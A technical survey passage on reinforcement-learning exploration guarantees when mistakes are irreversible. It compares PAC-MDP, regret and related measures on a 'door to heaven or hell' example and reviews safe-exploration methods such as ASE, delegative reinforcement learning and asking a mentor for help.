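The paper reads the theorem as showing that the agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated", and the weak point is the step from "inaccessible" to "incapacitated". The paper argues that an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself, whatever it did, would have lost much of its capacity to act. It compares this to mental hospitals, where even pens are a risk. But it concedes that, under a narrow definition of destruction, the event might become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity. For example, an agent that permanently boarded up a dangerous door would satisfy the theorem and be no worse off.

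The PAC-MDP proof has the same exception. Its claim that the agent must open the door holds only when, as in the original example, the agent has no other way of putting the door out of reach. Suppose s0 has a third action, "board up", which earns nothing and leads to a state where the agent can only stay and earn 0.5. In the good MDP, an agent that boards up the door on its first step makes one mistake. After that, V* is 50 and the agent is optimal. It can no longer reach heaven, but only one step counts as a mistake, the same as for the agent that falls into hell. An ignorant agent could not board up the door on purpose, though, because it does not know what "board up" does until it has tried it.

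To check the theory, Cohen and colleagues ran three asymptotically optimal agents in a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three agents explored until they fell into a trap, so, averaged over 20 runs, they did worse than an agent that leaves exploring to a mentor who knows where the traps are. The agents planned only six steps ahead and by approximation, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

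An agent can decline to explore, but it then gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point to AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs all computable environments by their prior probability and maximizes expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring for good. In their simplified example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a doubtful one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the doubtful action never giving any reward. At the start, trying the doubtful action once has an expected value of 0.5875, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. After a failed try at step 100, the agent's probability that the doubtful action will never give any reward has risen to 102/103, and the expected value of another try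 is less than 0.46. The agent therefore takes the safe action from then on, even though the doubtful one may begin to give reward at step 200.

The paper calls this "reasonable behavior" and illustrates it with one author's childhood memory of wondering whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. To meet a PAC-MDP guarantee that covered the possibility of flight, he would have had to find out.

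## Do other performance measures notice the fall?

Researchers also score learning agents by average loss, regret, long-run reward and expected return. In the door example, where staying in s0 earns 0.5 per step and no action in X earns any reward, some of these scores hardly change when the agent opens the door, and others get worse with every step it spends in X. This depends mostly on whether the score compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state or from its starting state.

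### Measures that move with the agent

Strehl and Littman introduced average loss as an alternative to counting steps. In a run of T steps, the loss at step t is V*(s_t) minus the discounted reward the agent collects from t to the end of the run. The average loss is the mean of these losses. Unlike Kakade's count, it depends on the size of each shortfall.

If the agent opens the door on its first step, the difference is 50 at that step and 0 at every later one, because V*(X) is 0 and the agent collects no reward. Its average loss is 50/T, or 0.00005 for a run of a million steps. An agent that always stays does as well as possible, but its average loss is 0.00495, about a hundred times higher. Its rewards stop at the end of the run, while V* counts rewards that continue forever, so the agent appears to fall short in the last few hundred steps.

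The formula in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) does not have this flaw. It multiplies the agent's error at step t by 1 − γ^(T+1−t), which is close to 1 for most of the run and drops to 0.01 at the last step. An agent that always stays makes no errors, so its average loss is 0. The agent in X still has an average loss of only 0.00005. The cautious agent from the earlier example, which inspects the door 400 times and then stays for good, has an average loss of 0.015, 300 times that of the agent in X, which gave up everything.

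Every PAC-MDP bound also implies a bound on average loss. If at most B steps count and each of them loses at most 1/(1−γ), the average shortfall over T steps is at most

ε + B / ((1−γ)·T)

In the door example, where the R-max bound is eight trillion steps, the second term falls to 1 after 800 trillion steps. This calculation requires no assumption about traps.

Discounted regret along the path is the sum of the shortfalls V*(s_t) − V^A(c_t), not their mean. This sum stopped at 50 for the agent that opened the door at once. A regret bound is useful if it grows more slowly than T, because the average shortfall then goes to zero. A sum that stops growing meets this condition. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents for very general environments, Majeed (2021) calls the corresponding criterion "pseudo-regret". It requires the average shortfall to end up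 no larger than ε. An agent can satisfy it while making infinitely many mistakes. For example, if ε is 0.4, an agent that stays in s0 but inspects the door at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes a mistake at every inspection, but the inspections become so rare that the average shortfall goes to zero.

In the undiscounted version of Kakade's count, the fall may add no mistakes. Kakade divides the run into cycles of T steps. At each step he compares the reward the agent can expect in the rest of the cycle with the most any algorithm could expect there, and he counts a mistake if the difference, divided by T, exceeds ε. Let T be 100 and ε be 0.01, which corresponds to a tolerance of 1 in the discounted examples. Suppose an agent stays for 99 steps and opens the door on the last step of the cycle. It loses 0.5 in reward within that cycle, or 0.005 after dividing by T, so none of the 100 steps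 counts. The agent has also lost all its future reward, but it starts the next cycle in X, where no algorithm could earn anything, so no later step counts either.

In Majeed's definition, a policy is asymptotically ε-optimal if, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε. He points out that this amounts to making only finitely many mistakes larger than ε. Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit their number in advance, but PAC-MDP sets a polynomial limit, which has to hold only with probability 1−δ. In the door example, the agent that opens the door at once, the cautious agent and the agent that always stays are all asymptotically optimal, but an agent that inspects the door forever is not.

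Like Lattimore and Hutter, Majeed remarks that an agent would be asymptotically optimal "if it jumps into a trap". He gives this as one reason researchers usually assume ergodic environments, and leaves the problem open.

His thesis also defines a stricter criterion, which requires a policy to be near-optimal after every possible history, including the empty one at the start. An agent that opens the door on its first step misses this criterion by 50. Majeed concedes that the criterion is too strict for an agent that does not know its environment.

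### Regret from the start

Undiscounted regret compares the reward the agent has collected with what it could have collected from its starting state:

regret after T steps = T · g*(s0) − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)

Here g*(s0) is the best long-run average reward per step from s0, which is 0.5 in the door example. Since g*(s0) does not change when the agent moves to X, the regret of an agent in X grows by 0.5 per step forever.

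The table compares three measures for four agents over a run of a million steps, ignoring how the end of the run affects the discounted sum.

| Agent | Non-ε-optimal steps at ε = 1 | Discounted regret along the path | Undiscounted regret from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspects 400 times, then stays | 398 | 15,139 | 200 |
| Opens the door at once | 1 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Stays 1,000 times, then opens the door | 390 | 5,000 | 499,500 |

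The cautious agent is the worst by discounted regret but the second best by undiscounted regret. It loses 200 in reward on inspections and nothing after that. The two agents that open the door lose almost all the reward, regardless of which opens it first.

The lack of discounting matters as much as the fixed starting point. On the staircase, R-max's slow descent loses only about 0.29 of the available 50 when measured from the first step with γ = 0.99, because most of the loss comes far in the future. R-max's undiscounted regret after a million steps is about 497,000, nearly as much as that of the agent that opens the door at once.

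Undiscounted regret therefore reflects both kinds of trap, but without further assumptions nobody can guarantee that it stays small. In the mirrored pair of MDPs, every algorithm loses at least a quarter of the possible reward in one of the two. Theorems that bound this regret have to exclude such cases, and many do so through the diameter D. D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) notes that D appears in both upper and lower bounds on regret. In the door example D is infinite, because no policy leads from X to s0, so a bound that grows with D gives no guarantee.

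Suppose instead that each step in X has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading back to s0. D is then 1,000, and the agent loses about 500 in reward per fall before it can resume earning 0.5 per step. An agent that tries the door 100 times before giving it up loses about 50,000 in total, however long the run, so its average reward still approaches 0.5.

A related quantity, the optimal bias span H, measures how much reward a fall loses rather than how long it takes to undo. It is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states when the agent behaves optimally from both. In this example H is 500. If X earned 0.4 per step, H would be only 100, while D would still be 1,000. H is never larger than D, so bounds that use H are tighter, but the algorithms that achieve them must be given H in advance.

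Tuynman and colleagues prove that a learner cannot reliably find this out. They construct a three-state environment in which H is 0.5 if a certain reward lies just below 0.5. If the reward lies just above 0.5 and a certain transition has a one-in-a-thousand chance, H is about 500. The number of samples needed to tell the two cases apart grows without limit as the reward approaches 0.5. They can estimate D to within a factor of four with a number of samples that grows with D², but their method needs a simulator. An agent on one unbroken path could find out whether there is a way back from X only by going there.

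### Expected reward under a prior

If an agent knows the prior, the distribution from which its MDP is drawn, it can be compared with the best strategy for that prior. Kakade describes this setting before he turns to his own criterion. The agent acts for a known number of steps, and the best strategy is the one with the highest expected total reward. He remarks that the distinction between exploration and exploitation is artificial here, since every action under the best strategy is chosen to maximize that reward.

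In the door example, let p be the probability that the agent is in the good MDP, where X earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, opening the door at once has an expected value of 99p, while staying forever is worth 50, so opening is better only if p exceeds 50.5 per cent.

Suppose p is 0.4. R-max opens the door anyway, and its expected value is at most 39.6, at least 10.4 less than that of an agent that stays. Opening the door brings a 0.6 chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 30, and a 0.4 chance of gaining 49, an expected gain of 19.6. By Kakade's count, however, the agent that stays would make infinitely many mistakes if it were in the good MDP.

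The number of steps left also matters. Without discounting, opening the door with N steps left earns p(N − 1) on average, and staying earns 0.5N. With 1,000 steps left, opening is better if p is above 50.05 per cent, and with ten steps left, if p is above about 56 per cent. With two steps left, opening is never better.

This measure scores a strategy before its outcome is known. If p is 0.6, the best strategy is to open the door, and in four cases out of ten the agent then spends the rest of its life in X without having made a mistake. The score also depends on the prior. If the prior gives traps zero probability, the risk of falling into one doesn't lower a strategy's score.

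Kakade notes that efficient optimal algorithms exist for single-state environments, but that computing the best strategy for several states is notoriously hard. He expects only weak guarantees when there is no prior and a malicious Nature chooses the environment after seeing the algorithm. The unavoidable loss of 24.7 in one of the two door MDPs is an example.

A Bayesian benchmark can still drop when the agent falls into a trap. Near-Bayes optimality, as Kawaguchi describes it, compares the agent with the best expected value given its current state and beliefs. The comparison applies at all but a polynomial number of steps. Once the agent has explored X, it correctly believes that nothing there earns a reward, so the benchmark falls to 0 along with the agent's own expected value.

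### Measures that rely on resets

In Fiechter's model, the learner can reset itself and must find a policy that is near-optimal from the start state. Episodic PAC bounds also measure performance from a start state, because the environment returns the agent to one after a fixed number of steps. An episode's error is the best expected reward from its start minus the expected reward of the agent's policy.

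Suppose episodes last 100 steps, and a learner opens the door at the start of 100 episodes before it concludes that staying is better. Each of these episodes has an error of 50, which is all the available reward. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner has a count of 100 and loses 5,000 out of 500,000, or one per cent. Without resets, an agent that opens the door loses everything but has a count of only one. With resets, the count is a reasonable guide to the damage, because an agent loses at most one episode's reward per fall.

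Uniform-PAC, proposed by Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, strengthens the episodic guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ, the limit on the number of bad episodes must hold for every ε at once, so an algorithm cannot keep making errors of ε/2 forever. This would not help an agent without resets if the benchmark were still V* of the current state. The agent that opens the door at once would have only one bad step for any ε below 50, and an agent on the staircase could have at most 10,000, the number of steps in the descent.

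Real robots often have to learn without regular resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) models occasional help as a small probability q, at each step, that somebody returns the agent to a start state. Ordinary episodic experiments reset the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, whereas a person who intervened every few hours or days would reset it about once every 100,000 to a million steps.

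In the door example, any q above zero makes X escapable. With q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, V*(X) is 24.9 and an agent that falls loses about 50 in undiscounted reward. With q equal to one in a million, it loses about 500,000, but V*(X) is only 0.005. The diameter is then finite, at about a million, but the discounted benchmark in X is almost the same as if help never came. An agent that ignores such distant help is near-optimal by Kakade's standard.

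Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring an agent that learns without resets. Continuing evaluation measures the average reward over the agent's whole life, for example how clean a robot keeps a house while it learns. In the door example, this gives 0 for an agent in X and 0.5 for one that stays. Deployed evaluation measures, at every step, how well the agent's best guess at a good policy would do from a start state, for example when the robot will later have to clean a different messy house.

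An agent stuck in X can still score perfectly in deployed evaluation. Suppose R-max needs only one try per action, which is enough in a deterministic environment, and opens the door first. After trying both actions in X, it knows that the door leads to no reward, so its policy in s0 is now to stay. That policy is worth 50, the maximum, although the agent will never be able to follow it. If R-max instead needs 100 tries per action, it can never finish learning about the door. If it also breaks ties in favor of the door, its policy in s0 remains "open the door", and it loses 50 at every evaluation. The score depends on what the agent learned before it was cut off, because each evaluation starts from s0, a state the agent itself can't return to.

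In environments where an agent can get stuck for good, Sharma and colleagues let it ask for an intervention.

### What "PAC" promises

PAC learning began with classification, where the learner's guesses do not affect the examples it is tested on. Kakade points out that reinforcement learning has no sharp boundary between training and testing, and that the agent's actions determine what it sees. Resets and simulators restore much of that boundary, because mistakes in one attempt do not carry over to the next. An episodic PAC bound can therefore guarantee that nearly all attempts are good, measured from the start of each attempt. On a single path without resets, a PAC bound guarantees only that nearly all steps are good given where the agent has ended up.

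When "PAC" refers to the policy that a learner outputs, the guarantee can cover more states. Tuynman and colleagues call an algorithm PAC if, with probability at least 1−δ, the long-run average reward of its output policy is within ε of the best from every state, including states that the agent may hardly ever see. Suppose s0 had a one-in-a-billion chance per step of leading to a state Z, where one action leads back to s0 and the other earns nothing and stays in Z. An agent that never reached Z would make no mistake there by Kakade's count. An agent that had to output a good policy for every state would need to find out which action leads back. Reaching Z to do so could take a billion steps, even though H is small because the way back is short. Tuynman and colleagues prove that, for an agent on one unbroken path, no bound polynomial in H on the number of steps needed is possible in general.

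The number of steps their own algorithm needs in this setting scales with SAD²/ε². For the door example with a one-in-a-thousand exit from X and ε = 0.1, this is 400 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the exit closes, D is infinite and the bound no longer applies. With a simulator, however, a learner could sample the door any number of times without entering X.

PAC-MDP has more than one definition. Kawaguchi's requires that, after a polynomial number of steps τ, the agent is near-optimal from its current state with probability at least 1−δ. If this must hold for all later steps together, it is stronger than Kakade's definition, which limits the number of mistakes but allows them at any time. Kawaguchi's own theorem is of Kakade's kind, since it holds for all but a bounded number of steps. In the door example, both definitions give the same result because the agent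 is near-optimal from its second step onwards.

Majeed lists the polynomial's usual parameters as the discount factor, the error margin and a measure of how well connected the environment is, such as the diameter. If the polynomial includes the diameter, which Kakade's does not, the guarantee is empty in an environment with traps.

Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) prove in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* that their agents can learn in a single continuous attempt "regardless of how they are initialized". Their method makes the agent spread its path as widely as its body and environment allow, so that one long run has the same statistics as many separate ones. This is ergodicity in the sense that concerns sequences of states, and it requires that the agent can reach those states. In their test task, a point mass must move to a goal, and a parameter β sets how easily it can move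 sideways. At β = 0.001 their method still succeeds where two standard algorithms fail, but at β = 0 the mass cannot move sideways at all. In the door example, once an agent has entered X, no policy can spread its path over both s0 and X.

The table lists what each measure gives for an agent that opens the door on its first step.

| Measure | Benchmark | Result in the door example | What a finite bound requires |
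|---|---|---|---|
| Non-ε-optimal steps (Kakade) | V* of the current state | One step | A finite MDP |
| Average loss (Strehl and Littman) | V* of the current state | 50/T, which goes to 0 | A finite MDP |
| Discounted regret along the path | V* of the current state | Stops at 50 | A finite MDP, for a bound that grows more slowly than T |
| Asymptotic optimality (Majeed) | Best value given the history so far | Optimal from the second step | The definition sets no finite bound |
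| Undiscounted regret | Best long-run average from s0 | Grows by 0.5 per step for ever | No traps, for example a finite diameter |
| Expected reward under a prior (Kakade) | Best strategy from the start | A loss of 50, weighted by the probability of the bad MDP | A known prior |
| Episodic PAC and Uniform-PAC (Dann and colleagues) | Best value from the start of each episode | One bad episode for each try | A reset after every episode |
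| PAC for an output policy (Tuynman and colleagues) | Best long-run average from every state | No guarantee, because the diameter is infinite | A finite diameter |
| Deployed evaluation (Sharma and colleagues) | Best value from a start state | 50 per step until the agent's policy for s0 improves, then 0 | A reversible environment, or interventions |

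## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are permanent?

An agent that learns only from its own experience falls well short of the best possible value in at least one of the two door MDPs. To do better, it needs knowledge about the door from another source, or someone who can advise or rescue it. Several algorithms have proven guarantees for such cases, but the guarantees use different benchmarks. Whether an agent loses anything by leaving a good door shut depends on the benchmark.

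### Practising on something similar

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, use the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two very tall buildings in 1974. Anyone planning such a walk would first want to practise on a similar rope a few feet above the ground. An agent using their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), likewise learns in safe situations before trying similar ones that could be dangerous.

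ASE is given the reward of every state-action pair in advance, with negative rewards marking danger, but not the transition probabilities. A pair with a non-negative reward can still lead to unavoidable danger, as when a tightrope walker has lost his balance but not yet hit the ground. Roderick and colleagues therefore define safety for sets of state-action pairs. A set is safe if no pair in it has a negative reward and it contains an action for every next state that can occur, so the agent can stay inside it forever. The designer gives ASE an initial safe set that includes the start state and lets the agent get from any state in the set to any other. Without some such knowledge, no algorithm could guarantee that even its first action was safe.

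The designer also supplies the analogies. For any two state-action pairs, an analogy matches up the possible next states and sets an upper limit Δ on the difference between their probabilities, summed over all next states. In Roderick and colleagues' example, a step on the practice rope corresponds to the same step at the same position on the real rope, and Δ is 0 if the ropes behave identically. A harmless fall from the practice rope corresponds to a fatal fall from the real one, so the agent can learn how likely the fatal fall is by using the practice rope.

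ASE has to know every next state that an action could lead to before it takes the action. It can find this out from a limited number of tries because the designer also tells it a number τ, such that every transition has either probability zero or probability at least τ. After n tries of a pair, the total error in the estimated probabilities is, with probability 1−δ′, at most

√( 2 · [ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / n )

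where S is the number of states. Once this limit plus Δ is below τ/2, the agent can rule out every next state that has not occurred, since a possible one would have had a probability of at least τ and the estimate could not have missed it. With six states, δ′ = 0.001 and identical ropes, this takes about 8,800 practice steps if τ is 0.1 and about 880,000 if τ is 0.01.

ASE adds an action to its safe set only if it has learned both where the action leads and a way back to the set that incurs no negative reward and accounts for every possible next state. The walker has to learn on the practice rope how to cross, turn round and return.

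At each step the agent computes the policy that would be best if every uncertain probability turned out in its favour, as in other optimistic algorithms. If all the pairs that this policy might visit are in the safe set, the agent follows it. If not, the agent finds where the policy would leave the safe set, identifies the pairs it would need to understand to get back, and tries their analogues. If it has no analogue to try, it marks the action as unsafe and plans without it afterwards. ASE thus explores only what it needs to follow the optimistic policy.

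### What ASE's theorem promises

The benchmark for ASE is the best policy within the safe region, which consists of all state-action pairs from which the agent can return to the initial safe set without a negative reward. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, ASE never takes an action with a negative reward, and the number of steps at which it falls more than ε short of this benchmark is polynomially bounded. A guarantee of safety at each step would be much weaker, because an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per step survives 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 runs.

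The comparison still starts from the agent's current state, as in Kakade's count, but the benchmark can no longer collapse, because the agent stays in a region where it can get from any state to any other. Roderick and colleagues assume that it has at least an even chance of making any such trip within H_com steps. If H_com is 10, a trip takes at most 20 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the best safe value from any state the agent visits is then at least 82 per cent of the best safe value from the start.

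Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the number of mistakes is

S²A · H / ( ε(1−γ) · ε̃² ), with ε̃ = min( τ, ε(1−γ)², 1/H² )

where H is the larger of H_com and 1/(1−γ). For two states, two actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives eight trillion, the same as the 2009 bound for R-max, as long as H_com is at most 100 and τ is not tiny. If H_com is 1,000, the limit is 100,000 times higher, because the agent may have to travel a long way for each piece of information. Roderick and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight, and they rely on experiments to show that ASE explores efficiently.

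They tested it in a grid world of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, which the agent can jump over, and in a platform game where a bad jump can send the agent over an edge. They compared it with R-max, with Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE), and with ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes takes a random one. All three could use the analogies, because learning would otherwise have taken too long. The table gives the average number of unsafe states that each algorithm entered.

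| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ASE and three other algorithms confined to the safe set | 0 | 0 |

MBIE and R-max both entered dangerous states despite their PAC-MDP guarantees. Among the algorithms confined to the safe set, ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than versions of R-max and ε-greedy, and fewer than a version of itself that enlarged the safe set in every direction. These results are averages over five runs in two small environments that the experimenters designed. The analogies were correct, so the experiments don't show how ASE performs when the designer's knowledge is wrong.

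### Why ASE leaves both doors shut

Suppose the initial safe set consists of "stay" in s0. ASE never opens the bad door, because it leads to X, from which the agent cannot return. It never opens the good door either, because that door also leads to a state with no way back, even though ASE knows in advance that X earns 1 per step. In both MDPs the best policy within the safe region is to stay, which is worth 50. ASE is therefore optimal under the standard used for it in the good MDP, even though it earns 49 less than an agent that opens the door.

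Here no assumption distinguishes the two doors, because the rule about returning forbids the agent to take either. Roderick and colleagues justify the rule by the danger of a "false safe island", rather than as protection from traps. This is a safe region with a safe exit that the agent cannot prove to be safe, perhaps because the island contains nothing similar to practise on. The best safe policy would leave, while the agent would stay and make a mistake at every step. R-max avoids this because it would try the exit. A "true safe island" has no safe exit, so an agent that enters one may be stuck for ever and still satisfy a PAC-MDP count, like the agent in X.

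The benchmark excludes all islands, both true and false. It would have been possible to let the agent enter true islands and still keep it out of false ones, but the agent would then have had to check the safety of every possible way back from each island. The benchmark therefore leaves out a good door with no way back, even if the door is safe.

The analogies matter if the good X has an exit that leads back to s0. The door then belongs to the safe region, and ASE has to open it after practising on a similar one. Roderick and colleagues assume that a suitable analogue exists for every step of the way back. If this assumption fails, ASE rules out opening the door and may fall short of the benchmark for ever, but it stays safe.

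A false analogy is more dangerous. If the real rope sways in the wind and the practice rope does not, an agent that assumes Δ is 0 will walk onto the real rope having underestimated the risk. The same can happen if τ is too high. Suppose the designer sets τ at 0.1 and the true chance of a fall is one in 100,000 per step. In more than nine cases out of ten, the agent will complete 8,800 practice steps without a fall and then use the real rope without limit until it falls off.

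### Other methods that keep a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm used a similar rule eight years earlier, with a probability in place of certainty. The designer chooses a safety level, and the agent considers only policies from which, given its current beliefs, it could return to the start with at least that probability. They proved that choosing the best policy under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential computation in the worst case. Their algorithm therefore solves a stricter problem that is easy to compute. Every policy it accepts satisfies the original rule, but it may reject good policies that also satisfy the rule.

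Roderick and colleagues' agent uses its beliefs to judge which actions it can come back from. It may take an action if it thinks it can probably get back, so an overconfident belief can lead it into a trap. They say the method also assumes that the agent already knows how a state's observable features determine what each action does there. For example, a robot on a hillside would know what happens on a slope of a given steepness and would only have to find out how steep each place is.

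SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2016, assumes instead that safety changes gradually from place to place. It models the unknown safety of each state with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measured ones and gives each prediction a margin of error. The agent enters a state only if the pessimistic end of that margin is acceptable and it can get back. SafeMDP also assumes that actions have no random effects, and it aims to explore as much as it safely can rather than to earn reward. The agent will stop in time if the ground gets steeper on the way to a trap, but a sudden cliff behind level ground violates the assumption that safety changes gradually. A door is more like a cliff, since nothing in s0 indicates what lies behind it.

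Plaut and colleagues mention further methods that start from a fully safe policy and not a safe set. Those methods also need periodic resets.

### Rescue after the fall

If somebody can put the agent back in s0, the agent can open the door without knowing anything about it. But the rescuer's time is limited, so Sharma and colleagues' framework for learning without regular resets treats interventions as a scarce resource.

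Suppose R-max needs one try per action and asks for rescue as soon as it has tried both actions in X. In the bad MDP it opens the door, spends two steps in X and returns, losing about 1.5 of the available 50. It never opens the door again. In the good MDP it stays behind the door and needs no rescue. Rescue therefore lets the agent do well in both MDPs, because it can learn by trial and error without permanent loss.

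The size of the budget matters if the agent needs more tries. With m = 100, R-max has to open the bad door 100 times, so with 99 rescues it stays in X after the hundredth fall. The risky door, which leads to X once in a hundred uses, needs only about one rescue per hundred tries. Rescue may also be impossible, for example after a helicopter has crashed. In that case, any algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee again has to open the bad door.

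Somebody must also notice that the agent is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to recognize and avoid irreversible states, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions and less experience than existing methods, even though it did not know the irreversible states beforehand. A person doesn't have to watch constantly, but the agent still enters some irreversible states while it learns to recognize them.

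### An advisor who never opens a bad door

An advisor can help an agent before it falls into a trap. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the agent one extra action, which lets an advisor make the next move in the environment. The agent then sees what the advisor did and where it led.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and so never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that in every state, the advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed number. The rest of the time, the advisor may make mistakes, as long as they are recoverable. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

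The algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the policy that is best if that hypothesis is true. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before every action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent cannot be sure that the action is safe, so it delegates to the advisor.

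With the two doors, the agent has two hypotheses. If the door is bad, the advisor always stays. If it is good, suppose he opens it one time in ten and otherwise stays, which does no lasting harm because he can still open it later. When the agent picks the bad hypothesis, it stays without delegating. When it picks the good one, opening the door is the best action, but the advisor would never do so under the bad hypothesis, so the agent delegates to him. If he opens the door, the agent is in heaven. Each time he stays, the good hypothesis becomes less likely. With equal starting probabilities and a threshold of 0.01, the agent drops it after he has stayed 44 times, and never delegates the choice about the door again.

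In the bad MDP this agent loses nothing. In the good MDP the advisor has about a one per cent chance of refusing 44 times in a row, in which case the agent stays in s0 for ever. If the agent delegated at every step until it had decided between the two MDPs, its expected loss from the start would be 4.3 out of 99, nearly all of it from the delay. The algorithm takes somewhat longer because it spends some intervals on the other hypothesis. Without an advisor, no agent can keep its loss below 24.7 in both MDPs.

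Kosoy proves a bound on regret against the optimal policy from the start state, a stronger benchmark than ASE's. On a scale where the largest possible value is 1, the regret is at most proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like 1/(1−γ)^(1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the effective horizon about a hundred times longer, cuts the regret bound to about a third, and roughly triples the number of delegations. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the regret bound. The designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ in advance.

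The agent can do better than its advisor. In Kosoy's example, every action in the environment is safe, so even an advisor who acts at random meets the conditions. An agent that always delegated would never improve, and her algorithm has to learn which actions are best.

Her agent loses the most when the assumptions about the advisor are false. If he opens a bad door once, the agent treats this as proof that the door is safe. If he is too timid to ever open a good door, the agent gives up on it after the 44 refusals and loses 49. The theorem also doesn't cover an environment that is missing from the list of hypotheses.

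### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A list of hypotheses is hard to write for a complicated environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step their agent faces a situation and chooses an action, and the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, on that step. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened. It can ask a mentor what he would do in the current situation, and it then does the same. The goal is for the difference between the agent's chance of surviving T steps and the mentor's to vanish as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help goes to zero.

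To decide when to ask, the agent needs some way to apply one answer to other situations. The paper assumes local generalization, which limits the harm of reusing an answer. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice there by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof places the situations on a line and cuts it into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

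Suppose there are a million steps, 25,000 sections and L = 1. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 50,000, and one in 100,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 4 per cent of the sections and has to guess in the others, so it makes about 480,000 wrong choices. It has less than a one per cent chance of getting through all of them.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. In the example it is 25,000, one for each section, and it grows with the length of the run. If it is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, the agent can learn to predict the mentor. Plaut et al.'s algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight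 and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. The agent also asks the mentor unless the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a situation close to the current one, which limits the harm of each mistake. In a space of n dimensions, the difference between the agent's and the mentor's chances of survival then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from logarithmic factors.

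A guarantee that compares the agent with a mentor is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent may cause one too. If nobody can act as an almost always safe mentor for an application, it may be better to avoid that application altogether.

### From survival to reward

The 2024 paper deals only with survival. It ends with the open problem of whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets while asking for help ever more rarely. Plaut and colleagues answer it in the 2025 paper that contains the "Heaven or Hell" example. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each acts for T steps on its own path. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1.

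Their proof splits the regret in two using the total reward the mentor would earn if he acted in the states the agent visits. The mentor's actual total minus this hypothetical total is the loss from being in worse states, and the hypothetical total minus the agent's total is the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. In the example, the whole regret of T − 1 comes from being in a worse state, since the mentor could do no better in hell than the agent does.

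The loss from worse states can be limited by treating certain changes in the transition probabilities as the catastrophe to avoid. An agent that avoids catastrophe in every setting of the earlier kind will also tend to visit the same states as the mentor. The regret is then at most T + 1 times the total extra risk, so if that risk goes to zero, the average regret per step does too. The algorithm does not need to change.

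In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic and other factors. At this rate, ignoring constants, the agent would ask questions on about 3 per cent of a million steps in one dimension and on more than half of them in ten. In ten dimensions, the share would drop to one per cent only after about 10^44 steps. The agent needs so many questions because it learns only from the answers and has to cover the whole space of situations with them. Plaut and colleagues concede that the growth is "only barely sublinear" for large n and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data would help.

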